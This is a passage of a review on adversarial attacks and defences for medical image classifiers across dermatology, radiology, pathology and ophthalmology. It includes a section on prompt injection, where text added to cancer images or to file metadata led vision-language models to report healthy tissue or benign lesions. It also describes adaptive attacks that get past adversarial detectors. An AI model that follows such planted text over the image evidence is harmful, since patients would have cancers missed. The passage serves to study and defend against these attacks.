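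K = the largest value of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images. Pairs with the same label contribute zero, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. K was typically about 0.00025 for seven radiology collections and 0.0001 for four collections of everyday images. The closest such pair was therefore about 2.5 times as close in radiology. This estimate depends on a single pair, so one mislabelled duplicate could distort it.

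Konz and Mazurowski trained six networks on each collection and measured how much FGSM raised the loss. The loss tended to rise more on collections with a larger K, with a correlation of 0.47 to 0.77 at a budget of 1/255, depending on the network, and 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. They also derive a lower limit on robustness that falls as K rises. The derivation assumes that a network is no steeper around perturbed images than around genuine ones, but their definition of steepness excludes perturbed images.

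They observed label sharpness but did not manipulate it, and radiology and everyday image collections differ in many other ways. The experiment also used only FGSM. In Ma and colleagues' results, iterative attacks erased the gap between skin images and chest X-rays that had appeared under FGSM.

Konz and Mazurowski also tested skin images. For detecting ordinary moles, label sharpness (K) was about 0.0001, lower than in any of the radiology collections. Some of the skin networks were about as robust as networks for everyday images, while others were less robust than those but more robust than the radiology networks. If label sharpness does cause the weakness, radiology classifiers should be more vulnerable than skin classifiers. A successful attack on a skin classifier would then be a good reason to expect attacks on radiology classifiers to succeed, but not to expect similar severity. Konz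 and Mazurowski did not test histopathology or retinal images.

### Colour, CT density and three dimensions

Even if the cause is the same, differences in how images reach the network could make an attack harder in one specialty than in another.

X-rays have one grey value per pixel, but ImageNet networks take three colour values, so developers usually copy the grey value into all three channels. An attacker who can reach the network's input directly may change each copy separately. But a greyscale file stores only one value per pixel, so an attacker who alters the file must change all three copies equally.

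Suppose the gradients for one pixel's three copies are +0.03, +0.01 and −0.05. Changing each copy in its most harmful direction raises the approximate loss by 0.09 times the budget. Changing all three by the same amount raises it by at most 0.01 times the budget, because the gradients nearly cancel. Gradients in a real network may cancel less, but the example shows how an attack on the network's input could overstate the danger from an altered file. Ma and colleagues gave their chest classifier three-channel images and did not mention any rule that kept the channels equal.

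CT adds a second complication, because the difference in density that one grey level represents depends on the range the software selects. Scanners record density in Hounsfield units, in which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. If the software divides the range into 256 grey levels, each level covers about 6 units when the range is 1,500, as it might be for lungs, but only about 0.3 when it is 80, as it might be for the brain.

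CT files usually store whole Hounsfield units, so the smallest possible change to a brain scan's file would move a pixel by about 3 grey levels. An attack limited to one grey level could not change the file. Tissue outside the chosen range appears as pure black or white, and small changes to it have no effect. Konz and Mazurowski add that Hounsfield units have a precise physical meaning, so close inspection of the values might reveal an attack that someone viewing the image would miss.

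A CT or MRI volume also contains far more values than a photograph. A hundred slices of 512 by 512 pixels hold about 26 million values, 174 times as many as a 224 by 224 colour image. By Goodfellow and colleagues' reasoning, the extra values should help an attacker, which might offset the difficulty of altering many slices at once.

### How many patches reverse a slide's diagnosis

A program that classifies a whole pathology slide has to combine the results from the slide's patches, and how it combines them affects how many patches an attacker must change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a slide has 1,000 patches, each given a tumour score from 0 to 1, and that 800 score 0.8 and 200 score 0.2. The average is 0.68, so a program that reports a tumour when the average is above 0.5 would report one here.

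Suppose an attack can lower a patch's score from 0.8 to 0.1, which takes 0.7 off the total. The total must fall from 680 to below 500, so the attacker must change 258 patches, about a quarter of the slide.

A weaker attack on every patch can have the same effect. If a universal perturbation lowers each score by 0.19, the scores of 0.8 become 0.61 and those of 0.2 become 0.01. No patch crosses 0.5, but the average falls from 0.68 to 0.49 and the slide's diagnosis changes. An experiment that counted only misclassified patches would record no successful attacks.

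Some programs look for small areas of tumour and report a positive result if any patch scores above 0.5. The numbers are then very different:

| Rule | Slide before the attack | Diagnosis after the attack | Patches the attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average above 0.5 | 800 patches at 0.8, 200 at 0.2 | No tumour | 258 |
| Any patch above 0.5 | 20 tumour patches | No tumour | 20 |
| Any patch above 0.5 | No tumour patches | Tumour | 1 |

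Under the any-patch rule, an attacker needs to fool the program on only one patch to create a false alarm, but on every tumour patch to hide a tumour. Foote and colleagues' universal perturbation hid the tumour in 84.8% of new patches. If its success on each patch were independent, it would hide a tumour spanning 20 patches only 3.7% of the time. But patches from one tumour resemble one another, so the errors would probably occur together and the true chance could be higher. Many programs also learn how much weight to give each patch, so an attacker might need to change only the most influential ones.

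Whole slides are difficult to test because of their size. *AdvMIL* (2022) describes a method for predicting patients' survival from slides. Its robustness tests cover, blur or recolour individual patches, but do not use computed attacks. *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) examines attacks on models that learn from groups of items with one label per group, as many slide models do.

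### Cropping and resizing

Most networks take a smaller image than the camera or scanner produced. Rodriguez and colleagues resized all their images to 224 by 224 pixels, while Ma and colleagues cropped theirs to that size. Pathology software usually cuts a slide image into patches instead of shrinking it, so it is more likely to preserve fine changes.

Shrinking an X-ray from 2,240 to 224 pixels across can average each block of 100 pixels into one. If an attacker changes each of those 100 pixels by 3 grey levels, the average typically moves by only 0.3 when the directions are random, but by the full 3 when they are all the same. Resizing therefore weakens a perturbation only if the attacker did not allow for it. Cropping removes any change outside the area passed to the network, and even a slight shift can move a perturbation away from the pixels it was computed for.

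Cropping can also remove the signs of disease. The public chest X-rays that Ma and colleagues used measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If they cropped these without shrinking them first, the network received less than 5% of each X-ray, which might explain why its AUC was only 0.61 before any attack.

Resizing does not seem to explain the difference in label sharpness. When Konz and Mazurowski resized their images or converted greyscale ones to colour, the order of the collections stayed the same.

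### From phone upload to hospital archive

Two classifiers can be equally vulnerable even if one's images are easier to tamper with. Finlayson and colleagues described hypothetical frauds in dermatology, radiology and ophthalmology, but not in pathology. The table lists their examples alongside a typical route an image takes from the patient to the classifier.

| Specialty | Typical route | Imagined fraud |
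|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | Phone or dermoscope, upload, clinic record | A dermatologist alters images to justify unnecessary operations |
| Radiology | Scanner, hospital archive, sometimes a drug company's trial | A company alters scans so that its drug appears to work |
| Pathology | Glass slide, slide scanner, laboratory archive | |
| Ophthalmology | Retinal camera, clinic record, screening service | An insurer alters images to avoid paying for surgery |

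A clinic has no control over a photograph before a patient uploads it from a phone. A chest X-ray usually passes from the scanner to the archive within one hospital, so altering it requires inside access or a security breach. Scans leave that protected route when a hospital sends them to an insurer, a trial or an outside service. Finlayson and colleagues note that American hospitals use many incompatible record systems and have no common way to verify that an image has not been altered.

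One proposed defense is for imaging devices to immediately store a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a later check would reveal any change to the file. This suits a hospital scanner better than a patient's phone, which the hospital doesn't control. It can't detect an adversarial patch that was in front of the camera when the picture was taken.

The chance that a doctor will notice an error also varies. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of an image-reading program that diagnoses without a clinician's input. The program detects diabetic eye disease. When such a program works alone, nobody may compare its answer with the photograph. Even when a doctor looks, Finlayson and colleagues warn that tampering would be hardest to spot in borderline cases, because specialists often disagree about them.

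## Whether defences and detectors carry over

A hospital whose classifier is easy to fool can retrain it to resist perturbations or add a detector that flags altered images. Most of the evidence on whether these defences carry over comes from experiments that rebuild the same method for each specialty. Far fewer experiments apply a finished defence to kinds of images it was not trained on.

### Detectors that read a network's features

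Ma and colleagues built detectors for their skin, chest and retinal classifiers. They attacked the images that each classifier had diagnosed correctly and recorded its internal features for the original and altered versions. They then trained a small second classifier on the features from 80% of the images to tell the two versions apart, and tested it on the rest.

One detector relies on kernel density, which measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images with the same diagnosis. Write z(x) for the features of image x, and x′ for each of the N training images in that class:

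KD(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

A training image with similar features adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds nearly 0. The parameter σ sets what counts as distant. An altered image tends to score low because the attack changes the diagnosis without making the features typical of the new class. Ma and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, presumably a misprint, since without it distant images would raise the density.

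Another detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which compares the distances r₁ to rₙ from an image to its n nearest neighbours, where rₙ is the largest:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/n) Σ log(rᵢ/rₙ)]

The detector computes one value for each layer of the network from the distances between an image and its neighbours. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they are when an image sits in an empty region. For example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of 1.7, while neighbours at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10 give 10.5. Two other detectors use the features directly, one of them after rounding.

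The table gives each detector's AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one.

| Detector | Attack | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | FGSM | 100% | 99.29% | 100% |
| LID | FGSM | 94.20% | 78.40% | 64.83% |
| LID | PGD | 99.52% | 95.20% | 92.72% |
| Features | FGSM | 99.97% | 99.97% | 98.65% |
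| Rounded features | FGSM | 98.87% | 87.63% | 86.53% |

When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the kernel density detector for each of the three kinds of image, its AUC exceeded 99% against all four attacks. LID did not carry over as well. Against FGSM, it was useful on fundus photographs but not much better than guessing on skin images. Ma and colleagues tested the skin detectors on at most 107 images, so chance could shift an AUC of 65% by roughly eight points either way, which is too little to explain the difference. FGSM also failed to change about 30% of the skin diagnoses, and LID may have missed those images because their features stayed close to those of the originals. That can't explain LID's result on X-rays, where FGSM almost always succeeded.

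Ma and colleagues think attacks on medical images are easy to detect because they shift the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image. They note that similar detectors often score below 80% against FGSM or BIM on everyday photographs.

Ma and colleagues also report that detectors "transfer perfectly" between attacks. A detector trained on FGSM images recognised BIM, PGD and CW attacks on the same type of medical image with an AUC of 100%, and one trained on PGD images did equally well. They did not test a detector trained on skin images on X-rays or fundus photographs. The transfer between attacks is probably overstated, because they trained and tested these detectors on the same underlying images, altered in different ways. That may be why the skin detector did better on attacks that were not in its training data than the ordinary skin detectors did on the attack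 they were trained for. It is also unclear which detector they tested, because the text refers to the rounded features and the table's caption refers to the unrounded ones.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in those tests tried only to change the diagnosis. An adaptive attack also tries to get past the detector, for instance by keeping the network's features normal. Ma and colleagues expected that such attacks might succeed, and *Medical Aegis* (2021) confirms this with an attack that imitated the features of unaltered images and completely bypassed the leading detectors of the time. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) describes earlier tests of the same attack on X-rays and fundus photographs.

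*Medical Aegis* proposes a replacement detector with an AUC above 90% against most attackers who know all its parameters. But its designers ran those attacks themselves, and a stronger attack may exist.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, independently tested five published defences. Two detected unusual features, and one of these also used adversarial training. The other three averaged several networks, removed noise from the image's features, or added layers meant to blunt perturbations. They first ran the attacks that the defences' designers had used and got similar results. They then ran attacks that took each defence into account, with the same perturbation budgets.

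Most of the apparent success disappeared under the adaptive attack. A chest X-ray system protected by a detector scored 90.4% under the original attack but 4% under the adaptive one. Three of the five defences left the system with an accuracy of 4% or less. The other two were harder to break, but accuracy still fell to between 14% and 23%.

These failures spanned chest X-rays, lung CT, brain MRI, retinal OCT and skin images. The skin test used a network that outlines lesions, and its Dice score fell from 0.83 under the original attack to 0.22 under the adaptive one. The results can't be used to rank the specialties, because Levy and colleagues tested most of the defences on only one kind of image. They also had to substitute different networks in two of the five defences. One of those two had made an X-ray classifier less accurate under the original attack (50%) than it was without any defence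 (62%), so the adaptive attack had little protection to remove.

Newer work uses similar ideas. Ashraf and colleagues trained a network to remove perturbations from chest X-rays before diagnosis. PGD had lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and cleaning the images raised it by up to 16%. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiological images that needs no training. It alters each image slightly and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes. The paper claims unusually high detection rates against white-box attacks and counts the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as evidence of strength. Such a failure by the detector's own designers is weak evidence, because the defences that Levy and colleagues broke had also looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

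Levy and colleagues advise hospitals to rely more on secure networks and digital signatures than on detectors. A digital signature reveals any change made to a file after signing, and DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already has a field for one.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst perturbation that the budget allows, as Dong and colleagues write it:

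minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause, and the developer chooses weights that minimise it. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it by running PGD against the current weights for each batch of images. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeat.

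Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In an invented example, weights A give an average loss of 0.2 on unaltered images and 3.0 on the worst perturbed ones, while weights B give 0.5 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select A and adversarial training would select B, although B does worse on average on unaltered images.

### Gains and costs by specialty

Dong and colleagues reimplemented adversarial training on fundus photographs, skin images and chest X-rays, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255 each time. The table shows their results under attacks with the same budget, using AutoAttack for fundus and skin images and PGD for X-rays. The first four rows give accuracy and the last gives AUC.

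| Task | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus, two classes | 71.3% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Skin, two classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 1.6% | 34.8% |
| Fundus, more classes | 50.0% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| Skin, more classes | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.1% | 20.9% |
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.117 | 0.355 |

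The defence helped in all three specialties. It also reduced performance on unaltered images, but whether the fundus or skin classifier lost more varied with the number of classes. With two classes, the fundus classifier lost 12.5 percentage points and the skin classifier 3.7; with more classes, the losses were 3.3 and 8.0 points. Dong and colleagues repeated the task with more classes on a much larger network and a compact one, and skin again lost more than fundus both times, by one to three points.

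The comparison also depends on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, the two-class classifiers were about equally robust after adversarial training, at 57.5% for fundus and 57.9% for skin. The seven-point gap in the table appears only at 8/255. Fundus still gained much more from the training at 1/255, but only because its undefended classifier started lower, at 12.8% against 36.9% for skin.

On chest X-rays, adversarial training did not lower the AUC on unaltered images, and with half the training budget the AUC rose to 0.736. Dong and colleagues suggest that X-rays are so alike that slightly perturbed copies act as useful extra training images. The protection was limited, however. The defended classifier's AUC stayed above chance (0.5) for perturbations up to 4/255 but was below it at 8/255.

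Some classifiers may appear robust only because they give every patient the same diagnosis. An attack can't change such a classifier's output, and its accuracy equals the share of patients who have that diagnosis. MART, a variant of adversarial training, scored 55.0% on unaltered fundus photographs in the two-class task and 49.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The drop is small, but 55% is close to guessing when there are only two classes. Dong and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, which can't distinguish a robust classifier from one that ignores the image. An AUC on unaltered images would show whether the classifier's output depends on the disease.

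Another variant, designed for medical images, trains on perturbations of several sizes. Ashraf and colleagues' review reports that it did better than standard adversarial training in its original tests on melanoma, retinal and chest classifiers. In Dong and colleagues' two-class tests, its advantage under AutoAttack was less than one point for both fundus and skin images, and on X-rays it did slightly worse than the standard method.

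Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training in every specialty. In Dong and colleagues' tests, each pass through the data took 3.3 times as long for fundus photographs and 3.8 times as long for skin images. It took about 11 times as long for networks that outline lesions or lungs. The extra time comes from computing the attacks, so it depends on the task and on how many attack steps the developer chooses. Gerhart and Iyangar also note that their skin defences needed more computing resources.

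These tests didn't include pathology, but the adversarially trained networks in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* resisted AutoAttack on colorectal tissue as well as on radiological and retinal images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points, with the largest drop on tissue. Together with Dong and colleagues' results, these findings show that adversarial training has raised robust accuracy in all four specialties. The sizes of the gains aren't comparable because the two teams used different budgets, image sizes and measures.

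A defence trained on one kind of attack may not cover others. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), robustness rose with the share of attacked images in the training set, but even at 75%, performance stayed below the level on unaltered X-rays. The hardest images to defend against came from a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures from text. Such a program may alter the anatomy as well as the pixels, in which case part of the remaining error comes from the changed anatomy rather than a weakness in the classifier.

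### Fast methods that fail on tissue

Running PGD on every batch takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, but not all of these carry over. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single-step attack such as FGSM. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's robustness to PGD falls to nearly zero, often within one pass through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

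*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training with perturbations that are always the same size, which teaches the network to withstand mainly that size. One network trained at 8/255 did well against FGSM at 6/255 but badly at 2/255, although the smaller perturbation should have been easier to withstand.

One study compared fast methods on everyday photographs (ImageNet-100) and patches of colorectal tissue (PathMNIST). It used the same network architecture throughout and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

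| Method | Photographs, unaltered | Photographs, AutoAttack | Tissue, unaltered | Tissue, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 49.38% | 15.52% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| AAER | 48.26% | 17.18% | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 57.26% | 18.56% | 84.88% | 35.54% |

N-FGSM and AAER were nearly as robust as SORA on photographs, but they gave almost no protection on tissue. Testing them only on photographs, or only with FGSM, would not have shown this. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on tissue without a significant loss on other images.

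SORA compares the loss gradient before and after each step. If the gradient's direction has changed a lot, the loss surface is curved, and SORA shortens the step for the next batch. On small everyday photographs it nearly always used the longest step allowed, while on tissue images it kept adjusting the step length. Without this adjustment, accuracy on tissue images under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of tissue images to their finer texture, the smaller distances between classes and the uneven class sizes.

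This is the clearest case of a defence that works on photographs but fails when rebuilt on tissue images. Neither kind of image was of skin, so it remains open whether fast methods would work on skin lesions.

### Reusing a defence on images it has not seen

Dong and colleagues come closest to testing reuse. They took a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and adversarially trained it on one collection of chest X-rays. They then tested it on three others without further training. With the best of three training methods, the AUCs were:

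| Collection | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.702 | 0.541 |
| CheXpert | 0.866 | 0.694 |
| PadChest | 0.627 | 0.505 |

They conclude that the robustness "generalizes effectively to diverse biomedical databases", but all of the databases hold chest X-rays, so the test covers a change of hospital, not a change of specialty. They also give no results for an undefended version of the model. That version might well score far below 0.5 under attack, in which case even the 0.505 on PadChest would be a real gain, but the published figures don't show the size of any gain.

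*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) defends a single vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, across many kinds of medical image. The model was trained on about 71,000 pairs of images and questions covering dermoscopy, fundus photography, OCT, X-rays, CT, MRI, microscopy and ultrasound. It first learned to imitate worked answers, and then received rewards for sound reasoning. In both stages, PGD altered the image before each update to make the model perform as badly as possible. The finished model can also process many noisy copies of an image and give the most common answer. This technique, randomised smoothing, guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the answer.

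With ordinary training, accuracy was 95% on unaltered images and about 25% under PGD attack. The defended model scored 84.45% under the same attack, so one model can stay fairly accurate under attack on pooled images from all four specialties. But the training and test sets contained the same eight kinds of image, so this result doesn't show whether protection carries over from one kind to another. The overall figure could also hide a failure in one specialty. MRI supplied 36% of the test questions and dermoscopy only 7%, so a model could get every skin question wrong and still reach 84.45%.

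No defence in these experiments was trained on skin images alone and then applied to X-rays, slides or retinal images. For most detectors, such a test would make little sense. Kernel density compares an image with training images of the same diagnosis, and a set of skin images contains none that match an X-ray's diagnosis. The features of two separately trained networks also don't correspond, so a detector trained on one network's features won't work on the other's. A detector that only checks how much a prediction changes when the image is disturbed could be reused across specialties more easily, with a new threshold for each.

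Adversarially trained weights are a better candidate for reuse, since Shafahi and colleagues found outside medicine that new classifiers built on robust features are also robust. Features learned from moles may still not be useful enough for diagnosing pneumonia, so the new classifier could be robust but too inaccurate to use.

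## Misleading text and shared image encoders in vision-language models

Most of the classifiers described so far each handle one kind of image. A vision-language model such as SafeMed-R1 handles many, so a single fault could affect dermatology, radiology, pathology and ophthalmology. For example, the model might use misleading text in or beside an image as evidence, or its image encoder, the part that turns pixels into internal features, might be easy to disrupt.

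### Misleading text in cancer images

Prompt injection means adding text to a model's input to change its answer. The first medical evidence for it came from outside dermatology. The preprint *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024) reports results for CT, MRI and ultrasound. The published version, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), extended the work to six kinds of image. Its 18 images all showed cancers confirmed by tissue examination, with three each from liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, endoscopy of the digestive tract, stained tissue sections and melanomas. The added text told the model to report that the organ looked healthy.

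| Model | Cancers missed without added text | Cancers missed with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues measured success as the increase in the share of cancers missed. Averaged over the models, this increase was 61 percentage points for tissue sections, 58 for CT, 49 for MRI and 32 for both ultrasound and endoscopy. Their written results give no average for the melanoma images.

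They call the weakness "modality-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on the kind of image. The results support the idea that it recurs in radiology and pathology, because the text worked on every kind of image with a reported figure, but they don't show that it is similarly severe in each. The figures differ by up to 29 points. Only the gap between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant, but three images of each kind are too few to rule out other differences. The increase in missed cancers is also limited by how many a model misses without the text. If it already misses 60% in one kind of image, misleading text can add at most 40 points. Every image contained cancer, so the experiment shows that text can make a model miss disease, but not that it can make a model report disease in a healthy patient.

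The safeguards Clusmann and colleagues tested mostly failed. Having a second copy of each model check the first answer and look for malicious content in the image didn't help with three of the four models. A reminder to follow high ethical standards cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did nothing for the other models.

Later experiments moved from these six kinds of image to particular specialties. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) lists surgery, histopathology and dermoscopy among them, and notes that the text in the histopathology study was there by accident. For misleading text, then, the finding on dermoscopic images followed findings on other images, so researchers did not have to extrapolate from skin.

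### One word on a dermoscopic image

Güler, Kraus and colleagues report the dermoscopy experiment in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*. They used 52 images, half of benign moles and half of invasive melanomas, all confirmed by tissue examination. In April 2026 they submitted each image three times to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the companies' websites. They then repeated the submissions after adding a single word that contradicted the diagnosis to a corner of the image, to the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the image) or to both.

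| Model | No added word | Word in the image | Word in the metadata | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fall to zero is less dramatic than it looks, because the models could barely do the task to begin with. When Güler and colleagues took the majority of each model's three answers, Gemini and GPT-5.4 each classified 30 of the 52 images correctly. Guessing would average 50% and would do at least as well as the models about one time in six. Gemini called 48 of the 52 lesions benign and missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. When a model gets so little information from an image, a written label can easily override it.

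The 0% accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. The added word was always wrong, so a model that ignored the image and copied the word would score zero. To do this to real patients, an attacker would need to know each diagnosis in advance, so Güler and colleagues present their result as an upper bound. But some harmful attacks don't need that knowledge. If an attacker labeled every image "benign" and the models copied the word as consistently as they did here, the models would miss every melanoma, yet their accuracy on these 52 images would be 50%, only 8 to 12 points below the starting figures. The experiment included no images with a correct or an unrelated word, so it can't show whether the models would copy any diagnosis they were given.

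Inconsistent answers and low confidence, two common warning signs, also failed to reveal the errors. Without the added word, each model gave inconsistent answers across the three rounds for 15% to 25% of the images. That fell to at most 2% with the word, so asking again would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable. The models' stated confidence, averaged over the three ways of adding the word, rose slightly. Their answers to other questions, such as the patient's age and the site of the lesion, hardly changed, so the reversed diagnosis came with an otherwise plausible description.

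The metadata result is the hardest to interpret because Güler and colleagues could see only what they uploaded and what came back. They didn't establish which metadata fields each website reads, at what stage, or which component passes them to the model. The result therefore shows a weakness in the three online services as a whole, and a hospital that sends only the pixels to the same models might not have it. Testing the models directly, with control over exactly what they receive, would settle the question.

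Surgical video gives some idea of how misleading text affects models that can otherwise recognise what they are shown. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips, ten of which showed bleeding. Three of the models recognised the bleeding every time. When false text denied the bleeding throughout the clip, accuracy fell to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Misleading text can therefore override evidence that a model would otherwise use, but it did so much less completely than on dermoscopic images. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Across all the surgical tasks, the same kind of text lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

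Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are the newest models in these three experiments, because Zhang and colleagues used older ones despite publishing two months after the dermoscopy study. Güler and colleagues acknowledge that these models' successors may behave differently.

### Why text attacks say nothing about pixel perturbations

Misleading text, such as the word "benign" in the corner of a photograph, works because the model reads it correctly. A person who saw the word would also read it and might believe it, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits small changes that mean nothing to a person.

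The metadata experiment changed no pixels, so in the notation used earlier, δ is zero and the altered image x′ is identical to x. A classifier that receives only pixels would give the same answer as before. We therefore can't infer anything from the models' errors about their robust accuracy R(f, ε), for any budget ε.

Text in an image can change pixels by far more than a perturbation budget allows. A dark letter on pale skin might change a pixel by 150 grey levels, while the budgets in most medical experiments are below 10. Text could therefore still mislead a vision-language model that resists every perturbation of up to 8 grey levels. A ResNet-50 trained only to distinguish moles from melanomas can't interpret words, but PGD reduces its accuracy to almost zero. Removing text from images would protect the vision-language model from misleading words, but it wouldn't help the ResNet-50 against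 PGD.

These experiments support only the claim that vulnerability to text attacks recurs across skin, radiology and pathology. Neither Clusmann's nor Güler's team tested images of the eye. The experiments don't support the claim that perturbations transfer from skin models to models in other specialties, because nobody computed a perturbation on a skin model.

Misleading text could plausibly cause errors for the same reason in each specialty, because a model's ability to read text doesn't depend on which organ the image shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, describes how CLIP will classify an object as whatever is handwritten on its label. It traces this to particular components in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written words into the final features. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy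 fell by 26% on average when misleading text appeared in the scene. This evidence comes from everyday images. To test the explanation in medicine, researchers could disable those components and check whether text stops affecting the model's output on skin images, scans and slides.

### One tokenizer for X-rays, retinas and skin

Attacks on the encoder do use pixel perturbations. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali and colleagues studied systems that convert an image into a sequence of codes called tokens. The encoder first describes each part of the image with a set of features. The tokenizer then replaces each set with the nearest entry in a fixed list and records which entry it used.

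A decoder can turn the tokens back into an image for an ordinary classifier, a simple classifier can diagnose directly from the tokens' features, or a language model can use the tokens to answer questions. The same tokenizer can serve many specialties, and anyone can download the weights of the four tokenizers that Loughzali and colleagues tested.

They tried two main attacks on chest X-rays, fundus photographs and dermoscopic images. The first used the correct diagnosis and the gradients of the classifier that reads the decoded image. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, it reduced that classifier's AUC to 0.013 or less with every tokenizer, but classifiers that read the tokens directly kept an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.78. The second attack used no diagnoses and no classifier. It pushed each set of features towards the nearest point at which its token would change, and then beyond it. This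 did little harm to the decoded images but badly harmed some of the direct classifiers. The table gives the direct classifiers' AUC before and after the second attack, again at 2/255.

| Tokenizer | Chest X-rays | Fundus photographs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.938 → 0.204 | 0.987 → 0.134 | 0.834 → 0.378 |
| UniTok | 0.921 → 0.790 | 0.980 → 0.791 | 0.821 → 0.581 |
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.877 → 0.874 | 0.951 → 0.879 | 0.762 → 0.753 |
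| FSQ | 0.869 → 0.856 | 0.954 → 0.730 | 0.743 → 0.721 |

The budget is one or two grey levels, depending on the scale. Loughzali and colleagues write in one place that the budget applies to intensities from −1 to 1 and in another that it follows "the pixel convention".

MedITok was the most fragile on radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology images. It has the same architecture as UniTok but was trained on medical images instead of general ones. Replacing UniTok with MedITok lowered the AUC under attack in all three specialties. This comes close to the test for a shared cause, which is to change one property and see whether robustness changes in more than one specialty. It is unclear which property of MedITok was responsible, because the two tokenizers may differ in other details of their training. The result is still a reason not to assume that an encoder built for medicine is safer than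 a general one.

Skin images again had no consistent rank, losing the least AUC of the three image types with MedITok and the most with UniTok.

Loughzali and colleagues also found that the number of altered tokens was a poor measure of how much an attack reduced performance. Suppose each feature is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, which becomes its token. Moving a feature from 1.4 to 1.6 changes its token from 1 to 2, and moving it to 9.4 changes the token to 9. Both alter one token, but 9 is a far more misleading value than 2. In a control attack that stopped moving a feature once its token had changed, 99% of MedITok's tokens changed, but the average AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.868. The full attack altered about as many tokens but moved the features more than twice as far, and the average AUC fell to 0.239.

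They then gave images altered by the label-free attack to LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that uses MedITok as its encoder. They used 20 images of each kind. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Question | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: what kind of image? | 100% | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray: which part of the body? | 100% | 90% | 60% | 5% |
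| Fundus: what kind of image? | 100% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Fundus: which part of the body? | 100% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Fundus: retinopathy that needs referral? | 85% | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| Skin: what kind of image? | 95% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin: benign or malignant? | 80% | 45% | 50% | 40% |

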